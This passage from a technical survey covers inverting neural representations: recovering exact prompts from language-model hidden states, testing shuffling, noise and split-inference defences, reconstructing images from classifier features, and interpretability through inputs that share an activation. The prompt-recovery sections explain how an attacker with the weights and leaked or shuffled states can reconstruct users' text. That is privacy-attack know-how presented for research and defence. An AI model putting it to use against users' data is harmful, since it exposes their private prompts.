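| Continuous search, standard settings | 73% | 17.8 seconds |
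| Continuous search, most thorough settings | 96% | 30.6 seconds |

SipIt was 27 to 47 times faster than the continuous search because it tries a token after every gradient step and stops as soon as one matches. The continuous search often runs its full 1,000 or 2,000 steps on a position before trying any tokens. It then tries a list of candidates and keeps the nearest one if none matches.

Słowikowski and Majewski show how an attacker or auditor can tell whether a recovery worked without having the original text. After choosing each token, the program measures the squared error between its hidden state and the target and adds it to a running total. For correctly recovered texts, the total stays around 10⁻¹¹. Otherwise, it jumps at the first wrong token and keeps rising because every later token follows a wrong prefix. By the end of the text, the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries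 differ by about ten orders of magnitude.

The signal is useful, but it doesn't depend on continuous search. Anyone with the weights can run a recovered text through the model and compare its hidden states with the target, whichever method produced the text. SipIt makes the same comparison before it accepts a token, and if no candidate passes, the user knows that something is wrong. Słowikowski and Majewski have a better argument for their method, which is that it helps researchers study the search itself. For example, it shows how the right token moves up the list of nearest tokens as the vector changes, and at which positions that token never reaches the top.

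### Who could carry out such a search

A token search needs the hidden state at every position and the model's weights, at least up to the layer those states come from. It also needs a model in which each state depends only on the current and earlier tokens. In an encoder such as BERT, each state also depends on later tokens, so even the first state can't be computed from the first token alone.

A company that runs an open model for its customers has both the weights and the hidden states, while users of a commercial chatbot have neither. Some systems run the first layers on the user's device and send only hidden states to a server, so the company might never receive the customer's text directly. An attacker could also obtain the hidden states from a leaked cache, since servers store intermediate results to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

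In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument concerns training data, not the hidden states a model computes from a user's prompt. They want the law to protect those states as it would the prompt. That seems right for systems that store the states at every position of a model with public weights, because the search can then recover the text word for word.

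### Shuffled and noisy hidden states

Encryption can hide a prompt from the company that runs the model, but standard cryptographic methods make the computation thousands of times slower. Three proposed schemes, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, avoid part of this slowdown by letting the company see some hidden states in shuffled form. The company might receive the positions in random order, the numbers within each hidden state in random order, or both. A hidden state with 4,096 numbers has 4,096! possible orders, which the schemes' designers argued are too many for anyone to search.

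Thomas and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover the text without first working out the original order. They adapted their token search to shuffled states from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, again with 1,000 texts and six layers. When they shuffled both the positions and the numbers within each state, the search still recovered between 99.0% and 99.9% of the texts exactly for Gemma and between 97.6% and 98.9% for Llama. The number of possible orders doesn't matter because shuffling moves the numbers without changing their values, which leaves enough information to tell the right candidate from the wrong ones.

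STIP and Centaur also argued on statistical grounds that shuffled states reveal very little. They cited a theorem about distance correlation, which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. On average, a randomly transformed and shuffled vector has no higher distance correlation with the original than a single number computed from the original with random weights.

Thomas and colleagues object that a single number may be enough to identify a token, because the attacker only has to choose from a finite vocabulary. In the toy model, each hidden state is one number, and the search still recovers the text. They also prove that one pair of quantities can have a lower distance correlation than another pair and still be easier to reconstruct. Finally, they point out that the theorem treats each vector separately, whereas a transformer's hidden states depend on the earlier tokens,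 and this dependence makes a position-by-position search possible.

They then tested whether other changes would protect the text. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B. The recovery scores, from 0 to 1, measure how much the recovered text overlaps with the original at the layer where the attack worked best. The last column compares the model's score on a general benchmark with the unprotected model's score.

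| Protection | Recovery without shuffling | Recovery with both kinds of shuffling | Model performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Small random noise | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Ten times as much noise | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector before the text | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Model rounded to 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| Model rounded to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

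Neither shuffling nor noise alone protected the text. The larger amount of noise made the model almost useless and still left most of the text recoverable. Only shuffling combined with a little noise protected the text without harming the model, whose score of 101.4% is within the benchmark's normal variation.

A smaller margin probably explains this. When the positions are out of order, the attacker must compare each candidate with states from the whole text, which creates more chances for a false match. In the toy model, the text "b a" has the hidden states 2 and 2, so the states alone no longer show which position is which. Shuffling the numbers within a state also makes different states look more alike. Noise that is harmless in the original arrangement can then exceed half the remaining margin.

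Thomas and colleagues do not claim that the combination is secure, because a better attack might defeat it. Shuffling in particular calls for caution, because a later paper, *When Shuffling Fails* (2026), reports that an attack on shuffled caches recovered all the tokens, though not necessarily their order, in eleven models.

### When some or all of the earlier states are missing

Another defence, Cascade, divides the positions of a text among several companies so that none of them sees the full sequence of states. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, who present Cascade alongside their attack in *Hidden No More* (2025), report that it withstands both that attack and earlier ones.

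If the state at one position is missing, the search can no longer check one token at a time. It has to guess that token and the next one together before it can compare anything. For GPT-2, this means up to 50,257² pairs, or about 2.5 billion. At 130 checks per second, checking them all would take more than seven months. Each further missing state multiplies the number of combinations by 50,257.

Trying likely tokens first makes short gaps easier to fill. If the right token is usually among the first 100 guesses, one missing state requires testing about 10,000 pairs of tokens, which is feasible. Ten missing states in a row would require testing about 10²² combinations, so the protection depends on how long the gaps are and how predictable the text is.

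In the extreme case, only the last hidden state is available. By Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, that state identifies the whole text in principle, and one run of the model can check any complete guess. But there is no way to confirm the first token before guessing all the others. Even with 100 plausible candidates per position, there are 10⁴⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens. SipIt's perfect results therefore do not show that anyone can recover a text from its last hidden state alone.

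So far, recovery from a model's last hidden state has been approximate. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert this state into input for a second language model, which writes its best guess at the text. The system recovered about half of the tokens in 16-token Wikipedia passages. The share fell as passages got longer, although the general meaning survived better than the exact words.

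Zhao and colleagues describe the decline as an information bottleneck. It may be one, but a decoder's mistakes cannot show that the information is missing from the hidden state, because the decoder may have failed to learn how to extract it. Some of the correct tokens may also come from the second language model's prior instead of the hidden state.

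## Reconstructing images with trained inverters

A program can recover text by trying candidates one by one because it can check each token of a finite vocabulary separately. This doesn't work for images, since even a small one has thousands of pixels and the later layers of a classifier depend on nearly all of them at once. The alternative is to train an inverter on many pairs of hidden states and images. The inverter can then reconstruct an image from any new hidden state in one forward pass.

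*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) showed that the method works on a large image classifier. The trained inverters took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 6 seconds for gradient descent. The method also worked on local binary patterns, a hand-designed image description that isn't differentiable.

On HOG, the trained inverter had a pixel error of 0.24, compared with 0.63 for gradient descent and 0.61 for the older HOGgle method. The trained inverter minimises pixel error, so this comparison favours it, just as Mahendran and Vedaldi's comparison with HOGgle favoured gradient descent.

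### The average of all the images that fit

Suppose a network gives the same hidden state to two equally common pictures, each only two pixels wide. One is white then black, (1, 0), and the other is black then white, (0, 1). An inverter trained on squared error has to choose a value p for the first pixel. Its average error is

½(1 − p)² + ½p²,

which is smallest at p = 0.5. The same holds for the second pixel, so the inverter returns (0.5, 0.5), a uniform grey. If the first picture were three times as common, it would return (0.75, 0.25). In general, the best possible inverter under squared error returns

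f(h) = E[x | h],

the average of all images x that produce the hidden state h, weighted by how common they are.

This average may not belong to the preimage, since the grey picture could have quite a different hidden state. It is still informative, because it is sharp where the matching images agree and blurred where they differ. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore read blur as a sign of what a layer ignores. But an inverter that is too small or poorly trained also produces blur, so a sharp detail is better evidence of what the layer keeps than a missing detail is of what it ignores.

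Other decoders avoid the average by returning one plausible picture. In adversarial training, a second network learns to tell real images from generated ones. It would soon reject (0.5, 0.5), because no real picture looks like that, so the inverter has to output (1, 0) or (0, 1). An autoregressive decoder generates pixels in order. It makes the first pixel white half the time, and when that pixel is white, it makes the second one black.

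A diffusion decoder starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At first both pictures fit the noise equally well, and the decoder's best guess is grey. As soon as the noise happens to resemble one picture more than the other, the next guess does too, and the resemblance grows until only that picture is left. Nash and colleagues used an autoregressive decoder in 2019 to study what classifiers ignore. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) chose diffusion instead, noting in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* that autoregressive decoders had mostly handled images of 32 × 32 pixels.

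### What survives in AlexNet

Dosovitskiy and Brox studied AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, the last of which outputs logits for 1,000 classes. They trained a separate inverter for each layer. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers closely resembled the originals but had less fine detail with each successive layer. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Reconstructions from the logits were blurred, but they still had the right colours and showed large objects in roughly the right places.

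Gradient descent gave sharper pictures from the later layers, but with the wrong colours and positions. Both results can be right, because descent may stop at an input that no camera would produce, while the inverter was trained only on photographs. The hidden state may predict colour well among photographs even if it does not among all possible inputs.

To find out how much AlexNet's training as a classifier had worsened the reconstructions, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained versions in which AlexNet's weights could change to improve them. The inverter then recovered images almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer, and much better than before from the fully connected layers. The layers are therefore large enough to hold far more of the image than the inverter can recover when AlexNet is trained only as a classifier.

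In the first fully connected layer, nearly all the recoverable information lay in which units were active. Replacing every positive value with the same fixed number hardly changed the reconstruction, while randomly setting half of the values to zero degraded it much more.

In all such results, the inverter may be filling in details that the representation doesn't contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG, SIFT and local binary patterns from greyscale images, so these descriptions contained no colour. The inverters still produced colour pictures, using a prior learned from their training photographs. Grass, trees, sky and sea often came out in the right colours, but people sometimes stayed grey and some areas got the wrong colour.

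Testing whether AlexNet retains colour therefore requires an object whose colour the prior would get wrong. Dosovitskiy and Brox made green and blue copies of a photograph of a red apple. AlexNet classified the red apple as a pomegranate, the green one as a Granny Smith and the blue one as a croquet ball, each with at least 93% confidence. The inverter recovered all three colours from the logits, including the blue, which it could not have inferred from ordinary photographs of apples.

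The inverter could perhaps have inferred blue from the label "croquet ball". To check how much the leading classes mattered, the researchers kept only the five highest logits and set the other 995 to zero, then did the reverse. The reconstruction depended mostly on the 995 lower logits. A low score for "lemon" or "swimming pool" apparently carries information about colour even when neither is in the picture.

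The result from keeping only five logits is weak evidence, because the inverter was never trained on vectors with 995 zeros and might fail on them for that reason alone. The successful reconstruction without the leading classes is more convincing.

### Pictures from class scores

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, showed that much of the blur in earlier reconstructions from logits came from the inverters. They trained an adversarial inverter on 64 × 64 images. It received a classifier's logits z together with 120 random numbers, so that the same logits could lead to different pictures. The second network scored each picture x as

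(w + Wz)·Ψ(x),

where Ψ(x) is a vector that it computes from the picture and w and W are learned weights. The part with w measures whether the picture looks real, and the part with W measures whether it fits the logits. A beautiful photograph of the wrong thing would therefore score badly.

The reconstructions could pass for the originals at a quick glance. They preserved colour, texture and background, but often got the objects' exact positions, number and left-right orientation wrong. Misclassified images were reconstructed about as well as correctly classified ones, which suggests that the classifier's errors do not come from a lack of visual information in the logits.

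Teterwak and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-152 classifier with an adversarially robust one, which had also trained on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. For each of 64 images, four people chose which network's reconstruction was closer to the original. They chose the robust network's in 76.5% of cases. Its reconstructions also differed less from the originals on an automatic measure of visual difference (0.314, against 0.376 for the ordinary network). The same people preferred the ordinary ResNet to another design, Inception, in 52.7% of cases, which is no clear preference with 256 judgments.

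The researchers conclude that robust logits contain more information about the image. Gradient descent also gives better reconstructions from robust networks, but this could be because their gradients are easier to follow. A trained inverter doesn't use those gradients, so they can't explain why its reconstructions are better too. However, the ordinary network might hold the same details in smaller or more complicated differences between logits, which this inverter failed to learn.

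The most direct check on a reconstruction is to run it through the original network. Teterwak and colleagues did this with 500 images from 50 classes. When the network had classified the original image correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same class only 54% of the time for the robust network and 49.3% for the ordinary one. An image that gets a different class cannot have the target logits, so about half of these reconstructions lie outside the preimage, even if they look convincing.

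This matters for another experiment, in which Teterwak and colleagues kept the logits fixed and changed the 120 random numbers. The pictures changed in pose, size and position. Some were mirrored left to right, but none were upside down. They take this to mean that the classifiers discard these details. That is plausible for mirroring, because the classifiers had trained on mirrored copies. But some of the variation could also be error by the inverter, which often misses its target. Mirroring the original photograph and comparing the logits would settle the matter without an inverter.

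They also tested images unlike the training set. The inverter for the robust classifier reconstructed recognisable handwritten digits and clothing, although both networks were trained only on ImageNet photographs. A prior over photographs does not easily explain this result. When the researchers rotated ImageNet pictures by 90 degrees, however, the reconstructed animals were badly distorted, while textures such as brushwood survived. Animals in the training photographs are nearly always upright, so the distortion could come from either the classifier or the inverter.

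### What differs between samples

Bordes and colleagues used variation between samples as their main tool. They studied self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabeled images to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image. In these networks, a backbone produces a vector of 2,048 numbers, and a small projector on top transforms it further. Only the projector's output has to be similar for the altered copies. After training, users normally discard the projector and use the backbone's vector for other tasks.

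The researchers trained a separate diffusion decoder for each kind of vector and drew several samples from each vector. They took details shared by all the samples to be encoded in the vector, and details that varied to be missing from it. The samples from one backbone vector showed the same animal in the same pose and at the same size, while samples from the projector's output varied far more. The backbone also retained the object's scale, the background colours and whether the picture was in greyscale, although many researchers had assumed that this kind of training removes such information. The training removes it mainly in the projector.

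Bordes and colleagues checked the samples by running them through the network again and ranking 50,000 validation images by how close their vectors were to each sample's. The original image should rank first. Its average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for four self-supervised networks, but 5.65 for a network trained with labels. Variation between samples is therefore better evidence about the self-supervised networks than about the one trained with labels. Even a rank of 1 means only that no other validation image was closer, so small mismatches could remain. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) shows three generated images for each vector with their distances from the target, so readers can judge each sample.

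Details that all samples share are harder to interpret than details that vary. Every sample of a dog has a nose because the decoder has learned that dogs have noses, whether or not the vector encodes one. A decoder that always fills a gap in the same way would also make a discarded detail look retained. A shared detail is evidence that the vector retained it only if it matches the original and the decoder's prior would not have supplied it. The same caution applies to decoders that sample texts that produce the same activation in a language model.

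*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) avoids learned decoders by building invertible classifiers. The network's output has as many numbers as its input. The first few serve as logits, and the rest do not affect the classification. Combining one image's logits with the remaining numbers from another image and running the network backwards gives a new image with exactly the first image's logits. Any difference between the new image and the first is therefore something the logits do not determine. This method works only for networks designed to be invertible.

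### Training without real images

An inverter usually needs many images like those it will reconstruct, which an attacker may not have. Dong, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, studied systems in which a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the hidden state to a server. They assumed the attacker knows the weights of those layers but has no photographs.

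The method first makes 10,000 synthetic images. Many networks store the average and variance of their hidden values from training, so gradient descent can adjust random noise until it produces hidden values with similar statistics. This happens before the attacker has any target, so the inversion still takes a single forward pass.

The method then divides the network into small blocks and trains an inverter for each, starting with the first. Small errors can grow along the chain, so it adjusts each new inverter to work with those already trained. Training minimises three errors at once. The first is the difference between the block's true input and the recovered one, and the second is the difference between the original image and the final reconstruction. The third comes from the re-encoding check, which runs the reconstruction through the network again and compares its hidden states with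 the original's at every layer.

On RepVGG-A0, a classifier with 22 convolutional blocks, the method recovered images almost perfectly after five blocks, including small knobs on an oscilloscope. After 21 blocks, it still recovered outlines, colours and positions. On a ResNet-50, the recovered images were still recognisable after 42 convolutional layers. The method's average squared error on RepVGG was 0.013, compared with 0.080 for the best of five other methods. Two of those five were designed to train on real images but had to use synthetic ones here, so the comparison does not measure how well they would do with real images.

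The method recovered only the main colour from RepVGG's logits. Dong and colleagues say this is because the last layers rapidly filter out everything except the class. But better-equipped inverters recovered much more from the logits of AlexNet and ResNet-152, so the inverter may have caused much of the failure.

Another of their results shows that reconstruction quality depends on how easy a layer's output is to decode as well as how much information it contains. Quality dropped after RepVGG's second layer and rose again after the third. The third layer's output is computed from the second's alone, so it cannot contain any more information about the image and must instead be easier to decode.

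Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, also trained a generator without real images, but they wanted it to produce many different inputs that a classifier gives the same label. A generator given the label directly tended to produce similar images, so they hid the label in a random vector, as the position of the largest number, and penalized images whose features in the classifier were too alike.

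They applied this to classifiers of digits, clothing, house numbers and small colour photographs. For part of their analysis, they trained the generator until the classifier gave more than 95% of its images the intended label. The classifiers were confident about these images, which looked unlike anything in the training data. The generator learned only from the classifier's responses, so nothing kept its images close to real ones. Like the solver's samples from binarised networks, these images show that strange inputs can share a label with ordinary ones, but not what the classifier retained about any particular picture.

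### Current vision encoders

For several years, few researchers applied trained inverters to newer networks. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* attributes this partly to the resources needed to train a large inverter for every layer. For a network with twelve equal stages, the inverters together would need about 6.5 times as many weights as the network. The paper instead trains one small inverter per stage and chains them, so together they need about as many weights as the network.

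It mainly compares ViT, a transformer that classifies images, with DETR, which finds and labels the objects in a scene. Reconstructions from throughout ViT kept fine detail, while those from DETR's later stages gave objects more typical shapes and colours. When the researchers recoloured a scene, the reconstructions from ViT kept the new colours, but those from DETR's encoder shifted back towards the usual ones. As with the blue apple, unusual colours help to separate what the network retains from what the inverter fills in.

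The drift may come partly from the chain of inverters. Each one minimises squared error, so it returns an average hidden state, and the next one may turn that average into a typical object. From DETR's decoder onwards, the reconstructions had a larger pixel error than the dataset's mean image, a structureless grey. An inverter trained directly on pixel error could always return that grey image, so the excess error comes from the method rather than missing information.

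In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained inverters for a range of current encoders, using a squared-error loss and 115,000 photographs. They mainly compared SigLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and SigLIP2, which was also trained to write captions and predict hidden parts of images. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals at all four resolutions tested, as measured by two separate encoders. SigLIP was also trained on English-only data and SigLIP2 on multilingual data, so the training tasks may not explain the whole difference.

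At the lowest resolution, a 224 × 224 colour image and the encoder's output each contain 150,528 numbers, so the loss of detail cannot be due to the output being too small. Reconstructions improved at higher resolutions, although the image and the output were still equal in size. Allakhverdov and colleagues conclude that the higher-resolution encoders retain more detail. Part of the improvement could come from the models used to judge the reconstructions. They take images of a fixed size, and shrinking a large image to fit nearly removes distortions a few pixels wide.

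They also found that swapping red and blue in an image corresponds to one fixed operation on SigLIP2's hidden states. They estimated a matrix Q from 1,024 images and their swapped copies, requiring that Q preserve the length of every vector and that applying it twice change nothing, as with swapping the colours twice. Multiplying a new image's hidden states by Q and then inverting them gave almost the same picture as swapping the colours first. The inverter had trained only on photographs with normal colours, so its prior would have made this result less likely.

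Inverters can also work where another method recovers almost nothing. *Readout Representation* (2025) optimises a new reconstruction for each image. With a large version of CLIP, another encoder trained on captions, this often produced a single uniform colour. Allakhverdov and colleagues' inverter did recover recognisable scenes, though from a smaller version of CLIP.

In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) attached a ready-made diffusion model to three ImageNet classifiers. The diffusion model received each classifier's last hidden state that still has a separate vector for each region of the image. Reconstructions from the two newer classifiers, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, closely matched the originals in content, layout and colour. Those from the older ResNet50 had the right layout but less accurate colours and textures. Dosovitskiy and Brox's finding that colour and position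 survive deep into a classifier therefore holds for much newer networks too, though how well they survive depends on the network.

Neukirch and colleagues also averaged the vectors over all regions and trained decoders on the result. They then ran 10,000 reconstructions of each kind through the classifier and counted how often its first choice was the same as for the original:

| Classifier | Separate vector per region | One averaged vector |
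|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% |

The pictures from averaged vectors still looked natural, with quality scores close to those of an ordinary image generator, but most of them showed the wrong thing. A reader couldn't tell this from the pictures alone, which is why re-encoding is useful.

Repeating the check with a second classifier shows whether a reconstruction passes only on the network it came from. ResNet50's top prediction matched for 77% of the images reconstructed from SwinV2's hidden states, so their success does not depend on a quirk of SwinV2.

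Neukirch and colleagues consider averaged vectors too coarse for many purposes. Averaging removes the layout, but it cannot explain the wrong classes. These classifiers compute their class scores from the averaged vector, so the vector contains everything needed to reproduce the top-scoring class, and the decoder failed to use that information.

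## Reading an activation from the inputs that share it

A trained inverter is usually used to recover the one input that produced a vector. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) use an inverter to collect many inputs that produce nearly the same vector, and read the vector's content from what those inputs have in common. They study activations, which are any vectors inside a network, including hidden states and the output of a single attention head before the model adds it to the hidden state.

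Suppose "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" give nearly the same activation, while sentences about other people give quite different ones. The activation then encodes that the subject is John, but not what the sentence says about him. Bordes and colleagues interpret sampled images in a similar way, but here every sample must first pass a test on the original model.

### Sampling and re-encoding

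The researcher picks an activation site, such as the output of one attention head, and a query input, which produces the activation z there. Different inputs rarely give exactly the same activation, so Huang and colleagues relax the preimage to

B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}.

Here f(x) is the activation that x produces at the site, D is a measure of distance, and ε is a threshold.

Listing every possible input is rarely practical, so Huang and colleagues use a decoder, a small transformer that takes an activation and a label for where in the network it came from, and generates an input token by token. They train it on real inputs paired with their activations. This teaches it to reproduce the original input, so its samples tend to cluster around that input. To get more varied samples, they add noise to the activation and make unlikely tokens more probable.

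They then run each sample through the original model and measure how far its activation is from z. Samples within the threshold belong to the set, and they use some of the others as a contrast. The decoder can easily produce a plausible input whose activation doesn't match z, and this step keeps such inputs out of the set. Without added noise or extra randomness, between 11% and 42% of the samples fell outside the threshold, depending on the task.

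Re-encoding cannot reveal matching inputs that the decoder never generates. If the decoder generated only inputs about John's dog, when inputs without the dog also matched, a reader would wrongly conclude that the activation encodes the dog. Huang and colleagues checked for such gaps in a model that adds three-digit numbers, where they could test all 810,000 possible inputs. For eight query activations, the decoder gave no closely matching input an unusually low probability. For other tasks, they wrote inputs that lacked the supposed common property and confirmed that these fell outside the threshold, but this test covers only the exceptions that someone thinks of.

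### Two sites in an addition model

The addition model has two layers with four attention heads each. It reads sums such as "362+405=767" one character at a time and gets 98% of them right. Huang and colleagues measure distance as ‖f(x) − z‖/‖z‖, usually with a threshold of 0.1.

At "=", the model is about to produce the first digit of the answer. For the query 550 + 737, these are some of the samples for one first-layer head at that position:

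| Sample | Distance from the query's activation |
|---|---|
| 539 + 709 | 0.000 |
| 548 + 788 | 0.000 |
| 710 + 571 | 0.009 |
| 774 + 507 | 0.009 |
| 570 + 691 | 0.073 |
| 660 + 512 | 0.073 |
| 805 + 507 | 0.102 |
| 179 + 501 | 0.126 |

The tens and ones digits vary without affecting the distance, so the head's output holds only the hundreds digits. Swapping the two hundreds digits barely changes the activation. Replacing the 7 with a 6 changes it more, but the sample still falls within a threshold of 0.1. A threshold of 0.05 gives the reading "a 5 and a 7", 0.1 gives "a 5 and either a 6 or a 7", and 0.15 gives only "a 5". Huang and colleagues argue that different thresholds lead to compatible conclusions with more or less detail, as they do here.

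The other site is a second-layer head at the first digit of the answer. For the query 920 + 878 = 1798, the closest samples include 928 + 870 and 820 + 974, which have the same hundreds and tens digits as the query. The samples 966 + 831 (distance 0.030) and 942 + 851 (distance 0.058) are slightly further away. Their tens digits differ from the query's but still add to 9. So this activation holds the hundreds digits 9 and 8 and, for the tens digits, mainly their sum.

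The difficult case is when the tens digits add up to 9, because the ones digits then determine whether a 1 carries into the hundreds. The sample 874 + 927 is only 0.015 from the query, but its answer is 1801, so the next digit should be 8 instead of 7. The head's output barely differs between the two. Huang and colleagues found no reliable route for this carry anywhere in the model, and the tens digits added up to 9 in every sum it got wrong. The model got about 80% of such sums right, and they make up a tenth of all sums, which accounts for its overall error rate of 2%.

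Comparing sites for a single query shows how the model combines information. In one query, the hundreds digits were 6 and 8, and the tens digits were 1 and 6. One first-layer head held the hundreds digits, and another held the tens digits approximately. The hidden state after that attention layer held the hundreds digits, but it kept mainly whether the tens digits produce a carry, rather than the tens digits themselves.

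To test this account, Huang and colleagues replaced head outputs at "=" with outputs from sums that had different hundreds digits. The first digit of the answer depended on the heads whose samples shared hundreds digits, but not on the first-layer head that held the tens digits. That head mattered when they changed the tens digits instead. Once they had replaced the first-layer heads, replacing the relevant second-layer head had no further effect, as expected if that head only passes on information from the first-layer heads.

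### Counting letters, choosing names and recalling facts

Another small model counts how often a letter occurs in a string. For a query with three g's, Huang and colleagues sampled inputs with a similar hidden state at the letter to be counted, just after the first attention layer. All the samples were about g, but strings with either three or four g's came close. After the feed-forward layer that follows, which transforms each hidden state separately, only strings with three g's matched. In the second layer, a head copies the count to the final position. Samples from that position still had a count of three, but the letter being counted could be almost any letter.

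Huang and colleagues confirmed this route by changing one letter in the string and swapping in the resulting head outputs. They then repeated the test with completely different strings and found that the model also uses the string's length, since longer strings tend to have higher counts. The first test could not have found this because its strings had the same length as the originals.

The counting model also shows a weakness in the premise. The feed-forward layer computes its result from a single hidden state, so that state must already have contained the exact count, even though strings with different counts had similar hidden states. A property that varies among the samples may therefore still be present in the activation, with only a small effect that a later layer can amplify.

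Some small differences in a hidden state don't matter to a model's answers. In the addition model, the decoder could recover the first two digits of 982 from the hidden state at the plus sign. But no two inputs differ by more than 0.0184 there, so every input counts as a match at a threshold of 0.1. Replacing the hidden state with its average barely changed the answers. Distance alone cannot distinguish this case from the counting model's, so the interventions are needed.

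Huang and colleagues also studied GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier researchers had used several specially designed experiments to trace this behaviour to 26 attention heads. The samples agreed with the earlier account for 23 heads. For one head, the recipient was Justin in the query and in every matching sentence. For another, the names varied freely but appeared in the same order.

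Two of the three disagreements were about heads that attend to the earlier mention of a repeated name. Previous work had assumed that these heads copy the name's position, but the samples suggest that they copy the name itself. The third head seemed to hold almost no information, but the decoder had trained only on sentences of this type, so the samples could not reveal a property that all such sentences share, such as the repetition of a name. The method can only show how an activation distinguishes among the inputs in the chosen set.

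The GPT-2 experiments switched to cosine distance, which compares the directions of two activations and ignores their lengths. With the earlier measure, some queries had no samples within 0.1, although a threshold of 0.4 gave the same interpretations. The suspected cause is that GPT-2's activations have 768 numbers, compared with 32 in the addition model. A threshold of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in every model.

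The largest model Huang and colleagues studied was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, on a task of recalling facts. The samples from some upper-layer heads had general knowledge about the subject in common and sometimes predicted the model's mistakes. The researchers were trying out the method and did not attempt a full account of how the model recalls facts.

### Compared with a linear probe

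A more common way to study activations is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from them. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trains its probes on one set of inputs and measures their accuracy on another. This gives a clear score, but the researcher has to choose the property first.

That choice can hide how the model stores the information. If a probe correctly predicts the sum of two digits, the activation might hold only the sum, or it might hold both digits and the probe adds them. The samples show which is true. Huang and colleagues found an activation that held the digits 2 and 5, and other pairs that add up to 7 gave distant activations. When the digits added up to 9, they found activations that held only the sum. Further probes could also reveal this difference, but a researcher would have to suspect it before designing them.

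Probes are better at finding faint information because they can learn to read a direction in which activations differ only slightly, whereas the distance measure treats all directions alike. For example, a probe might detect the count before the feed-forward layer, which a threshold would miss.

Sampling also relies on someone noticing what the samples share. A reader will quickly spot a repeated name but could easily miss that two digits always have an even sum. Some shared features come from the decoder's prior. For example, nearly every GPT-2 sample has two names, whatever the activation. To help readers interpret the samples, Huang and colleagues shade each token by how much the activation changed its probability. They also had Claude 3, a language model, interpret samples from the addition model. It identified the main information at almost every site but made some errors.

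In *InverseScope*, Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025) replace part of this judgement with a score. For a proposed property, they calculate the percentage of samples that have the same value as the query. If the query's recipient is Mary and 90 of 100 samples also have Mary, the score for that query is 90%. They average this over many queries to get the feature consistency rate. The rate has to be compared with a baseline, because a property with two equally common values would reach 50% even if the activation contained no information about it. A person still has to propose the property, but does so after seeing the samples instead of before.

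### Larger language models

The decoder requires a lot of training. Huang and colleagues first trained a separate decoder for each site, which became impractical with many sites. Their shared decoder for GPT-2 Small covered 157 sites and needed 20 million training examples. Each new model and task still required a new decoder.

Luo and colleagues use GPT-2 Small as the decoder even when they study a larger model. They train it on the kind of text the task uses, freeze it, and add layers that feed the activation into every step of generation. One decoder serves many sites, with a small adapter for each. Most training runs took less than 24 hours on four data-centre GPUs. On the sentences about Mary and John, an average of 3.5% of their samples fell outside the threshold across all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, compared with 10.2% for InversionView. For the worst head, the figure was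 31.7%.

Luo and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-2-7B, using prompts that show a few translated words and then a new word to translate. In Gemma, the attention outputs began to encode the translation task around layer 13, but the new word only around layer 16. Earlier research had found that copying a hidden state into another prompt can transfer the task, but only from a narrow range of middle layers. Luo and colleagues attribute this narrow range to the delay, because hidden states between the two points encode the task without a particular word.

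They also report that their samples identify attributes, such as a city's language or continent, more accurately than a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of thousands. But the comparison used only one autoencoder feature for each attribute, while the decoder received the whole activation, so the result is weak evidence about how much information the autoencoder's features contain in combination.

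The 2025 method worked reliably only on inputs of a few dozen tokens. A later version of *InverseScope* extends it to models with up to 14 billion parameters and to inputs unlike those in its training data.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, train the decoder on the re-encoding test itself. They first teach a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to generate text from hidden states. They then train it with reinforcement learning, giving a higher reward the more closely a hidden state of the generated text points in the target direction. The target can be an actual hidden state or any other direction, such as an autoencoder feature.

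On hidden states from new texts, a single sample reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 (1 means the same direction), and the best of 64 samples reached 0.87. The best match in a collection of 10 million tokens averaged 0.60. These figures leave out the part that all hidden states share, which would otherwise make any two texts look similar.

But the reward is highest for the single best match, not for a varied set. Eight samples for an autoencoder feature contained the equivalent of about 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for passages found by searching the collection. When another language model described the feature from the generated samples, its description covered 38% of other texts that activate the feature, compared with 71% when it used passages from the collection. This error is to be expected when samples are missing, because whatever a narrow set happens to share looks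 like part of the content. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the gap to the low variety, though choosing more varied samples did not close it.

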